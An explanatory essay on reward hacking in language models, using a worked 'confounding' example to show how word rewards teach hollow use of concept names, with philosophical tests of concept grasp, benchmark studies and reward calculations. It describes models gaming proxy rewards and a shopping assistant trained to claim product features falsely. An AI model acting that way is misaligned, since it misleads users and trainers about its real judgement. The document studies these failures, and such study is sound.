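# When a model is rewarded for naming a concept instead of using it

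## Naming a concept and having it

Developers train language models partly by reward. A scoring procedure rates what the model writes, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. If mentioning a certain concept raises the score, the model may learn to mention the concept without learning to use it.

Suppose a model reads short summaries of medical studies, and for each one it writes a comment and accepts or rejects the study's causal conclusion. Its trainers want it to understand confounding, which occurs when a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so that the two are correlated whether or not one causes the other. For instance, if people who take vitamins also tend to smoke less, they may have healthier hearts even if the vitamins have no effect. The trainers have no convenient way to measure understanding, so they instead give the model one point whenever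 its comment contains the word "confounding".

Here is an invented study for it to read. Researchers followed 4,000 adults for ten years. Among those who chose to take a daily vitamin pill, 3 in 100 had a heart attack, against 5 in 100 of the rest. The researchers did not record who smoked, and they conclude that the pill prevents heart attacks. Two possible comments:

> People who choose to take vitamins may well smoke less, and nobody recorded smoking. Confounding could explain the whole gap, so these data don't show that the pill does anything. Verdict: reject.

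> This is a large study with a long follow-up. Confounding is always important in this kind of research, and readers should bear it in mind. I recommend acceptance.

Each comment earns one point, and each contains the *concept name*, the word or stock phrase that stands for the concept. The first comment is *grounded use*, where the name appears when and because the concept applies, and the right inferences and decision follow from it. The second is *hollow use*, where the name depends on nothing in the study and has no effect on the verdict. If a coin toss decided who took the pill, smokers would land in both groups in about equal numbers, and the first comment would no longer make sense, while the second would still fit word for word.

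A hollow comment can also end in the right verdict. A model that rejects everything it reads would be right about the vitamin study, and one comment alone might not give it away. (Philosophers have their own accounts of what having a concept takes, and most of them ask for more than one good sentence.)

The trainers' scheme is a *word reward*, which rewards the model for using a concept's name or related vocabulary, whether a person or a program checks for them. A *decision reward* instead rewards a choice, answer or test result that trainers can check without looking at the vocabulary. Here, the model would get a point for the correct verdict, whether or not it used the word.

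### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial, score and adjustment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, introduces it with the example of a thermostat that reads a room's temperature and turns a heater on or off. The thermostat earns a point when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action for each temperature. At first the policy is close to random, and the room swings between hot and cold. Over many rounds, the actions that led to points become more frequent, and the policy becomes sensible without anyone having to specify how heating works.

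A language model's policy is the model itself, seen as a rule for producing outputs from inputs. The input is a prompt, such as the study summary. The trainers *sample* outputs, meaning that the model writes with some randomness, so the same summary can yield many different comments. Each comment receives a *reward*, and an *update* then slightly changes the model's internal numbers to make well-rewarded text more probable. The reward usually comes once, for the whole text, and doesn't show which sentence earned it. The update therefore also reinforces whatever happened to accompany the word.

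A few lines of code can assign a reward by searching for a word or comparing a verdict with an answer key. For qualities that code can't check, developers often use a *judge model*, a language model that scores another model's output. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that such a reward inherits the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases. And if the trainers tell the judge to check only whether the comment mentions confounding, they have built another word reward, one that takes more compute than a text search.

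Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a common update method, samples several outputs for the same prompt and scores each one against the others. Suppose the model writes eight comments on the vitamin study and two contain the word, one thoughtful and one empty. Both score above the group average, so the update makes both more likely and gives them equal credit. GRPO also divides by the spread of scores within the group, which gives a rare success an especially strong push. Once all eight comments contain the word, every score equals the average and the word reward no longer provides a learning signal, whether the comments are grounded or hollow. *RePO* (2025), which proposes a variant of GRPO, describes this limitation for any group with identical rewards.

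### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The point given for using the word is a *proxy reward*, a score that training raises and that stands in for the quality the trainers want. The proxy has some basis, since people who mention confounding in ordinary writing have often noticed an instance of it, and before training the better verdicts might well tend to contain the word.

*Goodhart's law* describes what tends to happen next. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the example, the word was a fair sign of judgement as long as nobody rewarded its use.

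Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new ones, so someone checking the reward can detect the problem with new study summaries. That check can miss a model that has learned to earn reward by writing "confounding", because the model has generalised the wrong behaviour and will write the word on new summaries too.

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward while the wanted quality stays flat or falls. Formal definitions vary. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In one of the paper's examples, the owner of a cleaning robot cares equally about three rooms but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. The robot then scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning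 both the bedroom and the kitchen. Rewarding a model for writing the word "confounding" has the same defect, because a model that always writes it and accepts every study outscores one that never writes it and judges every study correctly.

Nearly every proxy fails this test. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the comparison covers all policies, including those that act partly at random, a pair of rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. A decision reward that checks only verdicts will usually count as hackable too, so a designer can't choose between rewards by that label alone. How far the two rankings diverge and how easily training finds the divergence matter more.

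*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a different threshold, counting reward hacking only when the trained policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. By that standard, a model that learns to name the concept more often while its verdicts stay the same hasn't hacked its reward. Trainers who meant to reward understanding would probably disagree. The wider definition, which includes cases where true reward stays flat as well as those where it falls, fits their complaint better. *Better Call Reward* (2026) recorded a flat result in a legal-reasoning model.

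Wang and colleagues argue that a reward compresses a judgement with many aspects into a single number, so quite different outputs can get the same score. Superficial traits that still score well are easier to produce than better reasoning, and training drifts towards them. Their examples include excessive length and deferential formatting. Concept names are especially prone to this because they are about as easy to produce as any such trait.

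### The teacher's password

Schools rewarded students for naming concepts long before AI developers rewarded models for it. In *Guessing the Teacher's Password*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a teacher who points to a metal plate beside a radiator and asks why the side facing away from the radiator is warmer. The student remembers the teacher using the phrases "heat conduction" and "heat convection" that semester, and offers one of them. Yudkowsky claims that the student has no belief about the plate, only verbal behaviour of the kind that earns a gold star.

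Yudkowsky's test for having a concept is whether a person can use it to predict what will happen. Someone who has the concept of heat conduction can take a few thermometer readings, apply the equation for heat flow and predict the next reading. Anyone who tried that here would also notice that conduction gives no reason to expect the far side to be warmer. Yudkowsky allows that the phrase can be a useful first step if the student goes on to ask what it leads them to expect. The essay offers an argument and some autobiography (at nine he "knew" that light was waves), but no data.

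In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman*, the physicist Richard Feynman (1997) recounts teaching electricity and magnetism to future teachers in Brazil. He gave them strips of polaroid, which passes only light polarised in a certain direction, and asked how to find that direction with a single strip. They had no idea, though they could recite Brewster's angle, the angle at which reflected light is completely polarised, and say which way that light is polarised. They saw that the light reflected from the bay outside the classroom was polarised only after Feynman told them to look at the water through the polaroid and turn it.

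Feynman found the same thing at an oral entrance exam. One candidate correctly worked out how far a slab displaces a ray of light, but afterwards told him that looking through a tilted book made of glass would deflect the image by twice the angle of tilt, which is how a mirror behaves. Feynman blamed the exams and the textbooks. A student at the engineering school showed him a dictated sentence that would be both the lesson and the exam question. The physics textbook defined triboluminescence as the light crystals emit when crushed, but didn't suggest crushing a lump of sugar in the dark to see the flash. The account is a memoir, told for effect, and it doesn't show how common the problem was.

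Yudkowsky's student is guessing, whereas Feynman's students had the words right, and one of them also had the calculation right. But they didn't connect "a medium with an index" to the sea outside the window. Feynman's case is more worrying for the trainers, because a model could define confounding correctly, pass a strict judge model's grading, and still accept the vitamin study.

A student who guesses a password knows that there is a teacher to please, but training can produce similar behaviour without that motive. A concept's name can spread through a model's comments simply because comments containing it scored better. Skalse and colleagues define optimising as a search that tends to move towards policies with higher proxy reward. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), in its summary of the research on reward hacking, attributes the gap to the proxy rather than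 to the optimiser's intent.

The student also first encounters the word and the concept together, in class, whereas a language model has already read an enormous amount of text before reward training, presumably including a good deal of competent writing about confounding. Rewarding the model for using the word may therefore weaken the link between the word and a concept the model could already use, at least some of the time, rather than teach it a new word without the concept.

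Exams are also weaker evidence about models than about people. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a short test works on humans because humans misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so someone who can define a haiku can normally recognise one. They asked seven models about 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. On the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example, 40% of those that involved editing one, and a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no classification questions, where guessing would get half wrong. All seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. Feynman's students also weaken the argument about humans, since they could define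 concepts they couldn't apply.

### Mistakes and lies

A model can write something wrong about confounding for reasons other than hollow use. It may misread the vitamin study, believe that the researchers recorded smoking and adjusted for it, and so accept the conclusion. Or it may see no confounding but allege some anyway to please a reader who dislikes the result. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of honesty in language models, distinguishes these cases. It defines inaccuracy as holding a false belief, and lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief with the intent that the listener accept it. It defines a model's "belief" as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive.

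| | If the model takes the study to be confounded | If the model takes the study to be sound |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded use | Names confounding, rejects | Raises no such objection, accepts |
| Honest mistake | Names confounding, rejects, though the study is sound | Accepts, though the study is confounded |
| Lie | Denies the confounding | Alleges confounding |
| Hollow use | Writes "confounding" | Writes "confounding" |

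In the first three rows, the comment depends on what the model believes, even when it says the opposite, but in the last row it doesn't. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) base a measure on this contrast in *Machine Bullshit*. The философer Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech that is indifferent to truth. The measure correlates a model's internal belief in a statement (the probability it assigns when asked a multiple-choice question) with whether it asserts the statement. A strong positive correlation indicates sincerity, including sincere error, a strong negative one indicates systematic lying, and one near zero indicates indifference. But the measure requires variation in what the model asserts, so it can't be applied to a model that alleges confounding in every comment.

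Liang and colleagues' main experiment suggests that reward can make a model indifferent to the truth while leaving its knowledge largely intact. An AI shopping assistant, built on the small open models Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, answered customers' questions about a product feature before and after training for customer satisfaction. With Llama-3-8b, claims that the feature was present rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the assistant had information that the product lacked it, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when it had no information either way. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth, more than confused about it. The models are old, and the reward was for pleasing customers, not for using a word, so the result applies to the confounding case only by analogy.

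Tests for lying are also likely to miss hollow use. Ren and colleagues compare what a model asserts under pressure with what it believes. They class non-committal remarks as taking no clear position and don't count them as lying. The remark "Confounding is always an important consideration" is true but makes no claim about the vitamin study.

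## Specifying what correct use of a concept looks like

Before trainers can reward grounded use of a word, they have to specify what a model must be able to do for its use to count as grounded. Philosophers have long argued about what gives a word meaning to its user. Three of their accounts can be turned into tests fairly easily, though each test has gaps.

### Symbols tied to things

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a formal system could have meanings of their own, and not ones "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes him. He called this the symbol grounding problem. If you tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, for example, every entry would lead you only to more Chinese words.

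*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes the two abilities Harnad starts from. People can discriminate (tell whether two things are the same) and identify (say what kind of thing one of them is). In his account, categories that come from the senses give meaning to a basic set of symbols, and combining those symbols gives meaning to the rest. For example, someone who can pick out horses and stripes could recognise their first zebra from a description of it as a striped horse.

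The corresponding test for confounding is to give the model study summaries that never use the word and see whether it can identify the confounded studies. Confounding can't be seen directly, as stripes can, so it would have to be a combined symbol, built from simpler ones such as "cause" and "outcome".

The main objection is that linking a symbol to a thing doesn't make the symbol *about* the thing. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) raises this objection and adds that none of the many proposed solutions seems to meet it. A supermarket scanner, for example, reliably links barcodes to products, but few people would say it has concepts of those products. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) goes further and calls the symbol grounding problem ill-posed, because Harnad assumed a ready-made system of symbols that then has to be connected to the world. It's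 also unclear how much of this applies to language models, which are neural networks. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, Harnad's target was symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate explicit symbols by rule.

Trainers need a looser notion of grounded use than Harnad's. The word has to fit the facts of the study, but the model doesn't need sensory perception.

### The parrot that says "red"

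The philosopher Robert Brandom, building on the work of Wilfrid Sellars, imagines a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot would do as well as a person on a test of sorting red things from others. Brandom denies that it has the concept of red, because the parrot infers nothing from what it squawks. It doesn't conclude that the thing is coloured or isn't green, and it wouldn't accept "That's scarlet" as a reason to say "That's red".

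On this view, having a concept means knowing what follows from the word, what it rules out and what would justify using it. For confounding, trainers could ask the model what the vitamin study's result still supports if smokers were less likely to take the pill, and what should happen to the gap once researchers compare smokers only with smokers. A model with the concept should also recognize that the objection would have little weight if a coin toss had decided who got the pill.

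Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed the standard objection that it is unclear which inferences determine a concept. If all of them do, two people who disagree about anything to do with red have different concepts of red. If only some do, we need a principle for choosing them, and nobody has found one that is widely accepted. A test writer can get around this by listing a few inferences that any epidemiologist would accept, although another test writer might list others.

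A more practical worry is that a language model could explain perfectly well that confounding undermines causal claims and then accept the vitamin study, because drawing inferences in words is what models have practised most. Sellars had part of an answer. He counted moves into language (from seeing to saying) and out of it (from saying to acting) as part of using a word, along with moves between sentences. The verdict on the study is a move out of language, so the test should include it.

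### Dependence on the facts

Causal accounts, which Fred Dretske and Fodor developed in different versions, tie a word's meaning to whatever reliably causes its use. The corresponding test is an experiment that changes whether the concept applies, keeps everything else as constant as possible, and checks whether the word appears when the concept applies and disappears when it doesn't. In the vitamin study, that means replacing "people who chose to take the pill" with "people whom a lottery assigned to take the pill".

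Fodor himself named the main difficulty, the disjunction problem. Suppose someone says "horse" when they see a horse and also, on dark nights, when they see a cow. Their use of the word then depends on the presence of a horse or a cow on a dark night. If meaning is just dependence, their word "horse" means "horse or cow on a dark night", and they make no mistake when they use it for the cow.

A model's remarks about confounding might also depend on the phrase "chose to", which appears in many confounded studies. A single edit that removes both the choice and the phrase wouldn't show which one the remarks depend on. Several edits that break different cues would make this clearer. The parrot also passes this test, since its squawk does depend on redness.

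A specification can require sorting, inference and dependence together. All three are tests of behaviour, and some philosophers would want more. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a framework from H. Chen and colleagues in which a machine may understand something on an ability-based account, because it behaves well and passes benchmarks, but fail a model-based account, because its internal representations are poor. Trainers who can score only what a model writes have to use the ability-based account.

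### Why a definition isn't enough

The easiest test is to ask for a definition. Mancoridis and colleagues give a formal argument about when this test is sufficient.

An *interpretation* of a concept is a function *f* that marks each relevant string of text, such as each poem that might be a haiku, as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f\**. People hold only some of the possible interpretations, and *F*ₕ is the set of those they hold. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that a person with an interpretation in *F*ₕ can answer correctly only if that interpretation is *f\**. For example, someone who believes that haikus run 5-8-5 syllables will get the definition wrong and will make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so asking for the definition exposes the mistake.

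A language model's possible interpretations form another set, *F*ₗ. If the two sets are the same, a keystone for people also works for models. But if *F*ₗ contains interpretations that no person holds, a model can answer the keystone correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call such failures potemkins, after the sham villages.

To look for them, the researchers chose 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases, and used definitions as the keystone. They tested two DeepSeek models (V3 and R1), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL, Llama-3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that defined a concept correctly then had to do three things with it:

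- Classify examples, for instance by saying whether two words form a slant rhyme.
- Generate an example under constraints, such as one about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
- Edit an example, perhaps by completing a haiku with a missing section, or by changing a game so that it gains or loses an equilibrium.

Averaging the seven models' published rates gives the following share of wrong answers after a correct definition.

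| | Classify (guessing: 50%) | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Some of this odd pattern may come from the tasks. A program checked the game theory answers, so the grading didn't depend on taste, but the constraints were demanding. One prompt asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated number and an exact count of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where nobody can gain without someone else losing). A model could fail that through a bookkeeping error. For the biases, the models had to match the majority opinion of three psychologists on whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a bias such as naive cynicism, so some of the 35% could be reasonable disagreement.

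When Mancoridis and colleagues made the keystone stricter by requiring several correct classifications as well as the definition, performance on further questions improved only modestly.

They also wanted to know whether the models held a wrong but stable idea of each concept or had no stable idea. They had nine models, including the reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini, each write five examples and five non-examples of every concept. Each model then judged its own work in a separate query. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, with GPT-4o at 32% and o3-mini at under 2%.

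Another automatic procedure started from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. After answering a question correctly, the model wrote five new questions on the same concept, answered them, made a subtly wrong version of each answer, and graded all the answers. Its grades were wrong 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this figure as a lower bound on misunderstanding because it misses cases where the model makes an unintended mistake and then marks the answer correct. However, the figure also counts arithmetic slips as misunderstanding.

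### The critics

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that the published error rates are double the actual ones. This is true for classification, where Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate so that 1 would mean chance, and reported 0.55 when the models got about 27% wrong. But the post also halves the generation and editing rates, which they had not doubled, and so gives 20% for each instead of the correct 40%.

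The post's better objection is that people, like Feynman's students, can also define concepts they can't use. Plenty of people can also give examples of something they couldn't define. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure how often humans fail the same tasks after giving a correct definition. Instead, they offer examples of mistakes that, in their judgement, no person who understood the concept would make. The post's author guesses that people would fail less often than the models did. That seems likely, but without the measurement, the claim that humans don't fail in these ways rests on intuition.

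A different criticism is that uneven performance need not mean sham understanding. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) rejects the idea that understanding must sit in one place, support every related ability and show up reliably in all of them. If understanding depends on several partly independent mechanisms, a good definition followed by a bad haiku may mean that one mechanism works and another doesn't.

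A specification needs separate tests for defining a concept and applying it, because a correct definition was a poor guide to whether these models could apply the concept. This is true however the disputes about understanding are resolved.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 32-concept test on models from 2026. In the closest study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to produce something that met a condition and then judge whether it did. The tests covered 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when judging their own examples of a concept and 0.67 when judging their own non-examples. Scores on some tasks were much lower. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which is within sampling error of chance, when asked to rewrite a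 multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct and then answer it.

This sort of self-agreement needs no answer key, but it is not enough to specify correct use, because a model can agree with itself and be wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of them, even after allowing for exam performance. This is thin evidence that consistency does any harm, since the study covered only ten models and found no such link across concepts within a single model.

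*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which includes more recent models, has 400 scenarios about human rights and the constraints people live under. A judge model scores whether each response comprehends the situation and whether it reasons well about what the situation permits. All 15 models scored higher on comprehension than on reasoning, by 24% on average. The gap was 12 to 13% for Claude Opus 4.8 and two Gemini models, and only 5% for GPT-6.1 Sol. If the judge's scores on the two scales are comparable, the gap between describing a concept and using it persists in 2026 models but narrows as they get stronger.

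A test should include sound examples as well as flawed ones. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a subtly false version of each by deleting a qualifying phrase or swapping key words. Most of the five models they tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, caught the false definitions but also rejected many true ones, sometimes inventing a fault. They had expected the opposite. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to be lenient, and often noticed a problem but accepted the definition anyway. Definitions in standards can be so terse that a fussy human expert might reject a few too. Still, a test containing only false definitions would have rated most of these models highly, just as a test containing only confounded studies would give a high rating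 to a model that calls every study confounded.

### Repeats and close variants

A model may also get a case right once and wrong the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how often this happens on 544 easy questions, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four, with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the logic.

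They sampled six answers to each question. If *c* of the six are correct, the single-try score is *c*/6. The consistency score is the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct, which is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. A model that gets five of the six right scores 83% on a single try and 33% for consistency. The family score is the product of the four questions' consistency scores, which is the chance that all sixteen drawn answers are correct.

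| | Single try | All sixteen correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models averaged 85.8% on the family score. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, it would answer sixteen in a row correctly only about 70% of the time. It does better because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model nearly always got wrong, and half from answers that varied between tries. Failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others, so a model's result on one version of a case is a poor guide to its results on the rest.

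These figures provide little evidence about concepts like confounding, because about 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. Human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right on one attempt, but nobody tested them on repeats and variants, so we don't know how people would do on the family score. A smaller finding is more relevant. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question and missed a changed detail, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition was different. A model makes the same kind of error when it objects to confounding in a study that assigned the pills by lottery.

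### Tempting wrong answers

Physics teachers faced a version of this problem with students who could state Newton's laws but didn't believe them. In 1992, David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory, 29 multiple-choice questions in everyday language with almost no calculation. On each question, students must choose between the Newtonian answer and several commonsense errors, many of which came from students' own spoken or written answers to open-ended questions.

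In one question, a large truck collides head-on with a small car, and students must say which exerts the greater force on the other, or whether the forces are equal. The forces are equal, by Newton's third law. Students who can recite the law still pick the truck, because the car is damaged much more. The question never mentions the law, so reciting it gets no credit, and the options include the wrong answer that a student who knows only the law's wording would be likely to choose.

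Inventory scores are sensitive to how a course is taught. In 1998 Richard Hake compiled results from 62 courses with about 6,500 students. Traditional courses achieved on average 23% of the improvement possible from students' starting scores, compared with 48% for courses built around discussion and activity. It is less clear exactly what the Inventory measures. Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller found in 1995 that students' answers didn't group by concept as its design would suggest, so a middling score may reflect scattered knowledge about specific situations, such as those involving trucks or hockey pucks.

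Such a test may not work as well on a language model. Exam makers typically try questions out on students and keep those that separate the stronger from the weaker. An article in Communications of the ACM points out that this calibration isn't guaranteed to hold for test takers who aren't human. A wrong answer that many teenagers choose may be one a model never chooses. Exam makers can still use the same method with models by collecting the wrong answers that models actually give about confounding and offering those as options.

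### A specification for "confounding"

As an example, suppose that 1,200 of the 4,000 adults in the vitamin study took the pill, and that the test writer has two versions of the full data. In both versions, the heart attack rate is 3% among pill takers and 5% among the rest.

| | Confounded version | Sound version |
|---|---|---|
| Who took the pill | People who chose to | People whom a lottery picked |
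| Pill takers who smoke | 16 heart attacks in 200 (8%) | 30 in 600 (5%) |
| Pill takers who don't | 20 in 1,000 (2%) | 6 in 600 (1%) |
| Others who smoke | 112 in 1,400 (8%) | 112 in 1,400 (8%) |
| Others who don't | 28 in 1,400 (2%) | 28 in 1,400 (2%) |
| Correct verdict | Reject | Accept |

The model should first *recognise confounding that nobody has named*. It is given the confounded version without the rows on smoking and asked only for a comment and a verdict. To pass, it has to say that pill takers may differ from the others in some way that affects their hearts, and give a plausible example. "Health-conscious people buy vitamins" passes without using the word "confounding", while "confounding is always a concern" fails because it doesn't identify any such difference. Further cases should have the same structure in another subject, such as a hospital with a high death rate because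 it takes the sickest patients.

A model that uses the concept correctly should also not allege confounding when there is none. This can be tested with a study that is bad for some other reason. Suppose a lottery assigns the pills, but nurses examine the other group every year while pill takers report a heart attack only if they remember to. The right verdict is to reject the study because the researchers counted heart attacks differently in the two groups. A model that has learned to pair rejection with confounding will give the right verdict and the wrong reason. The scorer should check whether the model alleges confounding, not just whether the word appears, since "the lottery rules out confounding" is a correct remark.

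Next, the model should *say which variable to adjust for* and what the adjustment will show. It gets the rows on smoking, the participants' blood pressure after five years, and the information that the pill is supposed to work by lowering blood pressure. The choices are to adjust for smoking, for blood pressure, for everything on record, or for nothing. The correct choice is smoking. Adjusting for blood pressure would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure, so "everything on record" works well as a tempting wrong answer. The model should then report that the gap disappears, with 8% in both groups among smokers and 2% in both groups among the rest.

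Finally, it should *change its verdict when the confounder is gone*. The sound version does this by bringing in the lottery, which leaves half of each group smoking. Balancing the smokers wouldn't be enough by itself. If people still chose the pill, a careful reader could object that they might also eat better, and the answer key would mark down a good answer. The lottery deals with diet as well, and a gap of this size is about three times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. To check that the model isn't just reacting to the word "lottery", the test writer can add a version where people choose their pills and a lottery gives away cinema tickets to participants. (Cases like these can also go into training, which raises separate questions.)

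A model that always claims confounding and rejects will pass some of these cases but fail the set, which is a reason to score the set as a whole over several samples. Requiring every answer to be correct may be too strict, because even GPT-6.2 Astra got at least one answer wrong in about one family in thirteen on much easier questions. Reporting the single-try rate alongside the family rate shows whether failures are occasional or consistent.

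Epidemiologists should take the test before any model does. Their answers would provide the human comparison that Mancoridis and colleagues lacked, and would reveal errors in the answer key, of which there will probably be quite a few. Kelly and colleagues had 251 families of questions that most of their human raters could solve, but threw out 115 after auditing them for ambiguity, wrong answers and variants that had drifted from the original.

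## Calculating what a reward pays for

Trainers can often tell which behaviour a reward favours before they train anything. They think of a few policies the model might end up with and work out what each would earn on average. For the confounding task, suppose that 40% of the studies are confounded and deserve rejection, while the other 60% are sound and deserve acceptance. The model might end up as any of these:

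- Policy A writes "confounding" in every comment and accepts every study, so 60% of its verdicts are right.
- Policy B checks each study for confounding, and the check is right 80% of the time on both kinds of study. When the check finds confounding, B says so and rejects. Otherwise it accepts without using the word.
- Policy C makes the same check and bases its verdict on it, but writes "confounding" in every comment whatever the check finds.

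Only B's use of the word "confounding" is grounded, and only B's use helps a reader judge whether the study is confounded. When B writes the word, the chance that the study is confounded rises from 40% to 73%, and when B leaves it out, the chance drops to 14%. When A or C writes it, the chance stays at 40%.

### What four rewards pay

The table gives each policy's average reward per comment. An apt use is one where the study really is confounded.

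| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the word | 1 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 1 for an apt use, minus *c* for an inapt one | 0.4 − 0.6*c* | 0.32 − 0.12*c* | 0.4 − 0.6*c* |
| 1 for the right verdict, plus λ for the word | 0.6 + λ | 0.8 + 0.44λ | 0.8 + λ |
| 1 for the right verdict | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Under the plain word reward, B earns less than half of what A earns. B uses the word on 80% of the confounded studies and 20% of the sound ones, or 44% overall. It loses the reward on the rest because it uses the word selectively, which is what makes the word informative.

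Training B on this reward could also damage its verdicts. On a sound study, one or two of every eight comments from B will wrongly allege confounding, and only those earn the point. An update that makes these comments more likely also makes B more likely to reject the study, because B uses the word when it rejects. B could end up alleging confounding in every study and rejecting them all, with 40% of its verdicts right, unless it happens to learn first to use the word without rejecting the study.

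Trainers who know which studies are confounded can subtract a penalty *c* for each inapt use of the word. B then beats A and C when 0.32 − 0.12*c* is greater than 0.4 − 0.6*c*, or when *c* is above 1/6. If *c* is above 8/3, the penalty is too high, because B scores below zero and loses to a policy that never uses the word.

Both limits come from the same rule. If a study has probability *p* of being confounded, using the word earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is positive only when *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). After a negative check, *p* is 1/7, so using the word loses reward on average if *c* is above 1/6. After a positive check, *p* is 8/11, so using it gains reward on average if *c* is below 8/3. B's lead over the best hollow policy is widest at *c* = 2/3, where writing the word blindly earns zero on average. (Calibration rewards, which score the accuracy of stated probabilities,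 develop the same idea.) But this reward does not depend on the verdict, so a policy that used the word exactly as B does and accepted every study would earn as much as B.

A designer might instead reward the verdict and add a small bonus λ for the word. C then beats B by 0.56λ, so shrinking the bonus weakens the incentive for hollow use but doesn't remove it as long as λ is above zero. A designer who compared only A and B could miss this and think a bonus of 0.1 was safe, because B beats A whenever λ is below 0.2/0.56, or about 0.36.

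Rewarding only the verdict does remove it, and B and C tie. Such a reward favours correct verdicts, but it doesn't by itself give the word meaning. Which policy emerges will depend on how the model wrote before training and on anything else that affects its comments. B may earn more if the model works out its verdict while writing the comment, because an honest look at the study would then help it get the verdict right. In this example, B and C do their checking elsewhere, so the comment doesn't affect the verdict.

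The trainers could also reward the verdict and add λ times the apt-use score. B then gets a higher reward than both A and C for every λ above zero, provided *c* is above 1/6. But someone has to know which studies are confounded, and an answer key for verdicts won't always show that, because a study can deserve rejection for another reason, as when nurses examine only one of the groups.

### Which of these rewards are hackable

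The word reward and verdict accuracy are a hackable pair under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because they rank A and B in opposite orders. A scores higher on the word reward (1 to 0.44), while B scores higher on verdict accuracy (0.8 to 0.6).

Whether the verdict reward with a bonus of 0.1 is hackable depends on what the trainers want. If they want only good verdicts, it isn't hackable on these three policies. It ranks C above B although their verdicts are equally good, but the definition requires reversing a preference, not just breaking a tie. If the trainers also want the word to mean something, B is worth more than C, and the reward is hackable however small the bonus. Even then, the verdict-only reward isn't hackable on these three policies, because it turns the preference for B over C into a tie. Skalse and colleagues call this a simplification of the true reward.

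It fails once a model can mix policies. Suppose the true values of B, C and A are 1, 0.8 and 0.6. A model that behaves like B 60% of the time and like A otherwise is worth 0.84, which is more than C, but only 72% of its verdicts are right, compared with 80% of C's. This reversal seems unlikely to do much damage. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking.

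### How GRPO magnifies a small bonus

Average payoffs don't account for how GRPO normalizes rewards. How strongly an update reinforces an output depends on its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

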